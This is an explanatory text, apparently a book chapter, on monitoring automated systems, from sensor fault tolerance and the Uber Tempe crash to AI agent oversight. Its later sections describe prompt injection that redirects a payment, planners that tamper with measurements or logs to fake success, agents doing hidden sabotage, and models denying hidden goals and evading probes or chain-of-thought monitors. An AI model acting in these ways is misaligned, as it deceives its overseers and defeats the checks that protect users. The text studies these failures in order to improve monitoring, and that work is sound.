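If the shuttle's scanner measures 30 meters to the nearest obstacle and its radar measures 12, at least one of them is wrong, but the two readings don't show which. The monitor can use the shorter distance for safety, but then the shuttle will brake whenever a fault makes an obstacle seem too close. If a third sensor also measures 30 meters, and no more than one of the three is faulty, the radar is wrong.

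The general condition, which control theorists call sparse observability, covers sensors that measure different things. Suppose up to q sensors may be giving false readings, in any combination and possibly in coordination. A monitor can always work out the true state if and only if, no matter which 2q sensors are removed, the rest still determine it.

The proof uses the indistinguishability argument again. Suppose the condition fails, so that all but some set of 2q sensors give the same readings in situations A and B. Split that set into two groups of q. In A, faults could make the first group read as it would in B, and in B, faults could make the second group read as it would in A. Every sensor then gives the same reading in both situations, so no monitor can tell A from B.

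If the condition holds, any two explanations of the readings that each treat at most q sensors as wrong must give the same state. Together they treat at most 2q sensors as wrong, so all the others are correct under both explanations, and those sensors determine the state.

If each sensor measures the whole state, tolerating q faults therefore takes 2q + 1 sensors, or three for one fault. Detecting that something is wrong requires only that the state stay observable after removing any q sensors, so two sensors are enough to reveal one fault.

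Counting sensors can be misleading when they measure different things. Suppose a shuttle has two satellite receivers that measure its position and a wheel sensor that measures its speed. If one receiver is always off by 5 meters, both position readings still change in step with the wheels, so the wheel sensor can't show which receiver is wrong. But the monitor can identify a faulty receiver whose reading suddenly jumps by 5 meters, because the wheel sensor shows that the shuttle didn't make that jump.

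### Checking data against physics

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) combine a sensor check with a check on motion. They designed their monitor to be simple enough to run on certified hardware. Much larger perception systems are usually too complex for that.

The sensor check divides the surroundings into a grid and uses lidar points to estimate which cells contain solid objects. If the perception software reports a car where no cell is occupied, the car is probably a ghost, meaning a false detection. If a cell is occupied where the software reports nothing, the software has probably missed an object. The smallest position error that the check is guaranteed to detect is √2 times the sum of the cell size and a safety margin, plus an allowance for measurement uncertainty. With 0.2-meter cells and a 0.3-meter margin, the first term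 is 0.71 meters. Buerkle and colleagues aim to detect errors of about 1 meter, roughly half the width of a lane, which would leave about 0.3 meters for uncertainty.

The motion check predicts where each object should be next and compares the prediction with the next measurement. If the software gives a car's speed as 13 meters per second when it is really 10, the prediction is 1.5 meters too far ahead after half a second, which is easy to notice. After a tenth of a second it is only 0.3 meters off, which could be noise, so longer intervals help to expose a lasting error. A sudden error shows up over short intervals, because a jump of 3 meters per second within a tenth of a second would mean an acceleration of 30 meters per second squared, which no ordinary car can reach.

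Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor by adding errors to the exact object data in a driving simulator. They report that it reliably detected position and speed errors large enough to threaten safety.

The motion check needs no extra sensor, so it works even on a shared world model. But it can't detect a consistent error, such as when a crooked camera shifts every object the same way, and it can't check the motion of a pedestrian the software never detected. Buerkle and colleagues say a monitor needs a redundant sensor to catch missed objects and ghosts. Physical limits can also be too narrow. On American Airlines Flight 903, the aircraft rolled faster in a real emergency than the designers had considered plausible.

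Bloomfield and Rushby favor a related idea in which the world model predicts the next sensor readings, and the prediction error gives continuous feedback on the model's accuracy. If the model shows an empty road but the scanner keeps returning points 12 meters ahead, the error grows until the model changes. But a wrong model can still predict the readings perfectly, as a model that omits the glass barrier would.

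### Finding the faulty module

Perception systems contain many modules whose outputs should agree, so a monitor can compare those outputs. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a method that computer scientists developed in the 1960s for processors that test each other. In this method, a working processor always gives a correct test result, while a faulty one may give any result. Identifying up to t faulty processors with certainty requires at least 2t + 1 processors, each tested by at least t others.

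Their example has five processors in a ring, each testing the next. If only one is faulty, the results always identify it. Five processors can be enough to identify two faults, but not when each has only one tester. Suppose processor 5 reports a fault in processor 1, processor 1 reports a fault in processor 2, and all the other tests pass. These results could mean that only processor 1 is faulty and its report on processor 2 is wrong, or that both are faulty. Adding modules to a car therefore helps less if engineers don't also add ways to compare them.

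In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) extended the method to modules that produce different kinds of output, such as the obstacles found by a camera, the obstacles found by lidar and a combined list. One of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. Others estimate probabilities or use a neural network. They tested the algorithms on Baidu's self-driving software in a simulator. In realistic scenarios, the monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in less than five milliseconds.

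Looking for the smallest set of faults makes sense if faults are rare and unrelated, but common-cause failures can make this method identify the wrong sensor as faulty. If fog prevents both the camera and the lidar from detecting a truck that the radar detects, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar is faulty. The probabilistic algorithms could allow for this, but only if engineers knew how often fog makes the camera and lidar fail together.

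### Acting to find out

A monitor can sometimes tell two situations apart by making the vehicle do something. If the shuttle's speed reading stays at 10 meters per second, the shuttle may be cruising steadily or the sensor may have frozen. Braking gently at 1 meter per second squared for one second should bring the reading down to 9. If the reading doesn't change, either the sensor or the brakes have failed, and either failure is a good reason to stop.

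Test actions take time and reduce comfort, and they have to be harmless in every situation the monitor is trying to tell apart. Gentle braking on a clear road is usually harmless, but driving forward to see whether an obstacle is real isn't. The time between tests also matters, because a shuttle that tests its speed sensor once a minute could drive with a frozen sensor for almost a minute. A planner that can alter its own sensors could also spoil the test, as the next section discusses.

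The result also has to reach the monitor by a route that still works. On the A340, the pilots tried to move fuel by hand and watched for the arrows that normally show fuel flowing between tanks. The arrows depended on the failed fuel computer, so none appeared. The fuel was flowing, but the pilots concluded that it wasn't and began trying other procedures. About six minutes after the transfer had begun, they saw the quantities slowly changing and realized that the fuel was moving.

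### The case for sharing

The planner usually has the best sensors on the vehicle, and a monitor with poorer ones will raise more false alarms. Suppose the planner's estimate of the distance to the car ahead has a typical error of 0.2 meters, the monitor's cheaper sensor has one of 0.3 meters, and the monitor raises an alarm when they differ by more than 1 meter. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the typical difference is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 meters. The difference then exceeds 1 meter in about 0.55% of checks, which at ten checks a second means a false alarm every 18 seconds on average. If the monitor's typical error were 0.1 meters, there would be one about every three and a half hours.

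Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring the difference to persist. If the monitor waits for three large differences in a row, the cheaper sensor causes a false alarm only about once a week. The wait delays a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 2 meters of travel at 10 meters per second. In practice, errors often last longer than one check, so the benefit is smaller. Airbus similarly required a deviation to last more than a second, so the short spikes on Flight 72 didn't get the faulty unit rejected.

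Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the planner and monitor can use separate world models without causing false alarms. They would rather combine several different perception systems into one good model for both. That model would be wrong less often, but any remaining mistake would affect both the planner and the monitor.

Whether a monitor should share the planner's sensors or have its own depends on how much harm a false alarm could do. An independent low-fuel warning is easy to justify because pilots have time to check it. An independent emergency brake on a busy road needs a much more accurate sensor, because each false alarm could cause a crash. The shuttle could reasonably use a separate scanner for solid objects directly ahead, which are easy to measure, and rely on the shared model for hazards that need more interpretation.

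### Monitors that read the same text

For a software agent, the text it reads takes the place of sensor data. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping a language model will follow them. A monitor that reads the same text may follow them too. This is worse than a shared scanner fault, because the attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works on both the planner and the monitor.

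Google's Chrome browser has a monitor that does not read the page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls Chrome's planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it uses page content to decide what to do. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the design this way.

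Parker acknowledges that the critic "has less context" but argues that it also has a simpler job. Without that context, however, the critic can miss an attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and an injected comment on the page replaces the company's account number with the attacker's. A description such as "pay $84 to this account" looks the same whichever account it refers to, so the critic has to treat both payments alike. The critic could also raise a false alarm if a shop requires customers to create an account before paying, because that step may look unrelated to the purchase to a critic that can't read the page.

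Hostile text on the page could still reach the critic indirectly. The planner reads the page before proposing an action, so the text could end up in the action's details, such as a message the agent proposes to send. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". Both models are also built with Gemini, Google's language model, so they may make some of the same mistakes even when their inputs differ.

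Chrome has other defenses that supply some of the missing context. A separate classifier reads every page to look for prompt injection, though Parker concedes it can't flag everything. Other checks limit the websites the agent can use, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before it makes a payment or sends a message. The user can look at the page and may notice the wrong account number. Google's two descriptions don't include figures for how many attacks the critic misses or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

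A monitor can also get context from a source that the attacker doesn't control, which is equivalent to having a separate sensor. For the electricity bill, it could compare the account number with the one on last month's payment. For the server-repair agent, it could list the files itself instead of relying on the agent's summary, or run the command on a copy of the folder and see what disappears. This test action carries almost no risk, but a malicious script might detect the copy and do no damage until it runs on the real folder.

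## Using what the planner knows

A planner's own actions can make sensors misleading, as faults and bad weather can. The server-repair agent could clear an error alert by editing the log that triggers it. A planner that could write to the shuttle's speed sensor could lower the reading during every braking test, whether or not the brakes worked. A planner doesn't have to be hostile to do this. If developers reward it for good readings, changing the readings may be the easiest way to get them.

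If the planner's action changes the sensor readings to show a good outcome that didn't happen, the monitor sees that false outcome. But because the planner chose the action, its internal state may still contain what the sensors no longer show.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of that system, the predictor, takes recent camera video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search program picks actions whose predicted video gets a high score from that model. The predictor and the search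 program make up the planner.

The search favors any actions that leave the diamond looking safe. Keeping thieves out would achieve this, but so would letting them take the diamond and putting a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The indistinguishability argument in the previous section shows that if both produce the same video, nobody can tell them apart by watching it. People can also look at the list of actions, but it is too complicated for them to follow. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but the owners would be adding them to guard against their own security system.

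To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must represent in some form what happened to the camera, which the people watching don't know. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report information like this, which is in its internal state but not in its normal output.

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure only if it could produce a model that gives an unambiguously wrong answer although it understands the question and knows better. An answer that the diamond is still in the room, for example, is unambiguously wrong if the diamond has plainly left. The clearest sign that a model knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. A solution must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the planner.

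### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to label correctly and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports the diamond's location as the internal state represents it. The human simulator extracts only the video and the actions, then infers and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

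Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the video and actions it contains. The direct translator outputs T(z), and the human simulator outputs H(v(z)), where H stands for human judgment. People label the training data after seeing the video and actions, so every label equals H(v(z)). Developers use only cases in which people are right, so every label also equals T(z). Both reporters therefore score perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. They differ only in cases where a person would be wrong, and nobody could label those cases.

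Labeling mistakes make this problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a human simulator that copies their mistakes still gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 100. Training would then favor the human simulator, which reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which it would fail. A counterexample shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work most of the time.

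One strategy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would answer incorrectly, so training would penalize it.

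The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a better detective, someone who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would catch every trick a human operator could devise and get a perfect score in training. But it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows, while the direct translator would report that attack. Giving people AI assistants improves the detective, but the problem remains if the planner knows something that the people and their assistants don't. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many strengths of oversight and then asking it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. This proposal seems open to the same objection if the model's ideal evaluator is just a very thorough person.

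Another strategy leaves the training data unchanged and penalizes complicated reporters. A direct translator ought to be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world.

The breaker replies that the translator grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, the translator needs a long procedure to get from atoms to "diamond". The human simulator stays the same size because people haven't changed. Suppose the simulator takes a billion parameters, while the translator takes 10 million for a small predictor and 2 billion for a large one. The penalty would then select the right reporter in early tests and the wrong one once developers scaled up the predictor. Christiano and colleagues saw more hope in penalizing computation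 time, but found a possible failure there too.

### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) makes the thought experiment testable. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Each example in its four datasets pairs a text with several measurements and a true outcome.

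| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's greatest shine and hardness, and whether its printed form includes "Diamond" | 25,000 |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 3,825 |
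| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a movie reference | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 |

Some examples are trusted, meaning their measurements always match the truth. The rest include "fake positives", in which every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. In one, a program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones without true labels for the untrusted examples.

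Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, as the vault's predictor does. They then trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers.

The most successful method used examples of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then tested whether it could also detect tampering that had made every measurement wrongly indicate a diamond.

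They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This probe originally scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 and 0.961. They caution against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because the underlying models may have differed.

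Their own method, ACE, addresses the problem of the two reporters more directly. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree confidently on some of the others, so that one may learn the truth while the other learns the measurements. On the diamonds, ACE came within 0.01 of the probe without using any untrusted measurements, so it could be useful against a planner that never leaves a failed attempt behind.

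The other two datasets were harder. On text properties, the tampering probe beat simple methods but did much worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On function correctness, nothing beat the simple methods. Neither dataset includes failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, so the probe had little to learn from.

Roger and colleagues also nearly produced a human simulator by accident. In one version of the stories, they added a note about whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe stopped working, probably because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. Retraining the whole model instead of just a probe raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some variants.

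All this tampering was written into fixed datasets, so nothing was trying to avoid detection. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a summary of the work, describes the probe as likely to be useful in practice but "not a robust technique".

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the Alignment Research Center's later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. Roger and colleagues explain that the trusted measurements agree because the diamond is there. If they agree for a different reason inside the predictor, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding that reason.

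### What activations can reveal

The strongest results of 2026 are on a related problem, detecting when a model makes a statement that it believes is false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of them artificial, in which the text itself shows whether the final answer is false. They then tested the probes on software agents that carried out a hidden side task alongside their main one. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

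The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. The difference was larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one large agent's steps after sabotage began than a language model did, and it cost much less to run. This comparison may overstate the probes' advantage, because the researchers had told the agents to carry out the sabotage as a side task. The activations probably reflected that instruction, which the monitoring models couldn't see. An agent that came up with the sabotage itself would have no such instruction for a probe to detect.

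Another of their tests is closer to the vault problem. Two versions of a model gave the same denials of having a certain hidden goal, but one had been trained to have it. No monitor could have told the versions apart by reading the denials, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar way to tell whether a model is hiding knowledge or has lost it. Its recognition signal persisted when models concealed what they knew, and fell to the level for unknown items when training had removed the knowledge.

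A probe can't detect a belief that isn't active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% when the prompt said the user was on a free plan. On the free plan the model behaved normally, and may not have "believed" it had the goal. An audit before deployment could therefore miss a harmful goal that the model would later pursue in other circumstances.

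A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Suppose those rates applied to 10,000 work sessions, 10 of them deceptive. At the 2% rate, the probe would catch about 6 deceptive sessions and raise about 200 false alarms. At 1%, it would catch about 2 and raise about 100. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini. It therefore measured how GLM represented the transcripts, which may differ from Gemini's internal state when it produced them.

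Even a probe that works perfectly on its training data may be measuring something other than truth. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn either one. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on a model that always lied to rivals, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006. It ranked almost every pair backward, as it would if it had learned the expected answer instead of the truth.

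The activations still contained the truth, and a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so reading the truth was easier than it would be in the vault. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires correct labels for cases where the truth differs from the expected answer. People can supply these labels for a game or for ordinary lies, but not for tampering they don't understand. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and also found that the training data strongly affected whether a probe separated the intended concept from misleading ones.

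### What written reasoning can reveal

Many language models reason in ordinary language before they act, writing out what is called a chain of thought. The server-repair agent might write that the alert depends on a certain log entry and that deleting the entry would clear it. A monitor reading this could block the command before it ran, and a person could see why, whereas a probe would give only a score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, calls this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but acknowledges that it lets some misbehavior through.

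Written reasoning is unreliable evidence if the model does important reasoning without writing it down. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without a chain of thought, and that developers have several times accidentally put training pressure on the reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the text can come to look better while the behavior stays the same. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore advises AI companies, all else being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice".

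Monitors have become better at reading what models do write. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that users can direct to look for something general, such as a privacy leak, or specific, such as a leaked email address. On 15,971 samples of reasoning, the monitor beat general-purpose language models by 1 to 31 points, depending on the model and the task. It also achieved the best results so far on OpenAI's benchmark for this kind of monitoring.

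Even a good reader can't find what the text leaves out, and readable text may not reflect the computation behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) shows that success on one of these points doesn't establish success on the other. In a study of security vulnerabilities, the researchers found relevant information in the models' activations and evidence that it affected their behavior. Yet a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always guessing the more common category. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the models' internals didn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

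By late 2026, probes could match or beat monitors that read only an agent's actions, at least in laboratory tests. Specialized monitors had also become better at reading a chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any potentially risky model, but they expect false alarms to be a challenge in real use. Models can sometimes learn to evade probes and chain-of-thought monitors. None of these results shows how to confirm that a reporter is a direct translator in cases that people can't judge.

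### Depending on the planner again

The braking monitor and the certificate checker are valuable because they work no matter how the planner chooses its actions. A monitor that relies on the planner's activations or reasoning seems to lose that advantage. It could fail for the same reason as the planner, and retraining the planner could make an existing probe useless.

How serious this is depends on how the monitor uses the evidence. If a probe can only add alarms to those of an existing monitor, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it. Adding the probe therefore can't make a miss more likely than with the existing monitor alone, however closely their failures are related. If the existing monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, 5% get through when the probe catches half of those, and 10% when it catches none. The probe does add its own false alarms. If a reassuring probe score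 instead allows the agent to skip another check, the planner's internal state becomes part of the trusted base.

It also matters whether the planner produced the evidence in order to be judged, as when an agent explains why its command is harmless. If training rewards approval, it will favor persuasive explanations, whether or not they are true. Certificates are also made to be judged, but a simple checker tests them against readings that the planner can't forge, so persuasion doesn't help them pass. Debate, covered in a later section, has a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's argument.

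Activations are closer to evidence that the planner doesn't control, because developers can read them directly and the planner doesn't choose which ones they see. A chain of thought falls in between. It is most informative when the planner writes it to work out what to do, and less informative when training has also rewarded how it looks.

Evidence can move from one category to the other. If developers reward a planner for a good probe score, training may change the activations that the probe reads without changing the planner's behavior. The same can happen more slowly if they retrain the planner after every alarm and keep whichever version sets off the fewest. This is a problem for the vault's reporter, which was originally meant to help select better actions. The more the search depends on the reporter's answers, the more it favors actions that the reporter gets wrong. Developers can keep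 a probe out of training to preserve it as an alarm, but then they can't use it to train the tampering away.

Internal evidence also can't reveal what the planner doesn't know. If the shuttle's world model shows an open road where there is a glass barrier, no probe will find the barrier in it, so another sensor would help the shuttle's monitor more. A probe would be more useful for monitoring the server-repair agent, which can edit the files its monitor reads and would probably have some record of doing so.

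## People as monitors

Many systems with automatic monitors also rely on a person to catch what the monitors miss. Someone in a control room might watch the shuttle's cameras, and a programmer might approve the server-repair agent's commands. People often know things that neither the planner nor its monitor does, such as what the user wanted or what a police officer's gesture means. But they are also slow, lose concentration, and come to trust a machine that is usually right. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the job designers give the person.

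### Four jobs for a person

| Job | What the person must perceive | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed action and what it would affect | Whether it is harmful, and whether the user wants it | Approve or reject it | As long as the action can wait |
| Watching and intervening | The whole scene, continuously | That the system is about to do something wrong | Take control | Often a few seconds or less |
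| Answering requests | The question and the images sent with it | A situation they have not been following | Give an answer | Seconds or minutes, while the system waits |
| Reviewing afterwards | Logs and recordings | What went wrong and whether it could happen again | Change the system, its rules or its staffing | Days or weeks |

The shuttle's planner issues many commands a second, so nobody could approve each one. Someone could watch and intervene, but a person who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the brake needs 25 meters to stop from 10 meters per second, 15 before braking and 10 during it. The automatic monitor needed 14.3 meters. A person who only responds to the system's requests for help doesn't have to watch as constantly, but this works only if the system detects that it needs help, and a planner that is wrong with high confidence won't send a request. Someone who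 reviews the system's behavior afterward has time to think but can prevent only future accidents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why watching a machine is harder than it looks. Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, and the argument has six premises:

- Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, with little thought about whether those tasks fit together.
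- The operator has to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload.
- Skills fade without practice. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
- Understanding the current state of a process takes time. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.
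- Nobody can keep watching for longer than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.
- The computer has the job because it does it better than the operator, so the operator can't check its decisions in real time.

These premises imply that automation leaves people the rare hard cases and takes away the practice and attention they need to handle them. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience. Bainbridge also suspected that the first generation of operators was relying on skills learned under manual control, which later generations would never acquire. At one plant, managers had to be there during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

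The argument is weaker for some systems than for others. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically, so no one needs to take over. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't build such a response and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. People are most useful when a system can't easily be shut down and failures develop slowly, as in the A340's fuel emergency, which developed over hours.

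The last premise is too strong as a general rule, because checking a result can be easier than producing it. A person can't recalculate the shuttle's planned path but can see that it leads into a van. This works only when the failure is visible, and Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide one. If a brake on the shuttle starts to drag, the speed controller might add power to compensate, and the speed would look normal until the motor could no longer keep up.

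### Attention and trust

The half-hour limit goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it made an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate rose only slightly. They still caught about three-quarters of the jumps, so "impossible" is an exaggeration for that task. But the jumps came about 24 times an hour, while a safety driver may wait months for a failure that matters.

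People detect a system's failures less well when the failures are less frequent, according to research reviewed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails is called automation complacency. Because of it, improving a planner can bring less benefit than engineers expect. Suppose a planner fails once every 1,000 hours and the person monitoring it misses 20% of the failures, which makes one missed failure every 5,000 hours. If engineers make the planner ten times more reliable but the person then misses 80% of the failures, there is one missed failure every 12,500 hours, which is only two and a half times better.

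Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, affects even people who are paying attention. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of computer advice, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

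### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash mentioned in the first section shows what can happen when a design depends on a watcher. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was traveling at about 45 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

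| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
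| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she had been moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

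Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that, it braked hard only if it could avoid the crash without decelerating at more than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 meters per second squared each second. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

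Those limits mattered more than the lost second. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, because the braking force would have built up slowly. The brakes could have stopped the car in about 21 meters if they had taken full effect at once.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo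 on priorities for the brakes.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But a television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone in the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

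Uber had ways to notice this behavior. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Until the previous fall, each car had also carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave that task to the driver, so it could run more cars with the same staff.

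Nearly every layer depended on another. Emergency braking depended on path prediction, which depended on a stable classification. The limits on braking made sense only if the operator was watching, and her attention depended on supervision that seldom happened. The sensors worked, but adding a person had given engineers a reason to weaken the automatic layers, so little else could prevent a crash when her attention failed. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

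### Help from a distance

Driverless taxi companies use remote assistance instead of a person in the driver's seat. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a person in an operations center. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't continuously watch any vehicle, and that the car can reject their advice. On February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

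Answering requests avoids the half-hour problem, because agents look at the screen only when something is happening. But they start without the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build. Waymo gives a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car moving at 10 meters per second travels 1.5 to 2.5 meters in that time. The agent still has to understand the scene and choose an answer, which is likely to take much longer.

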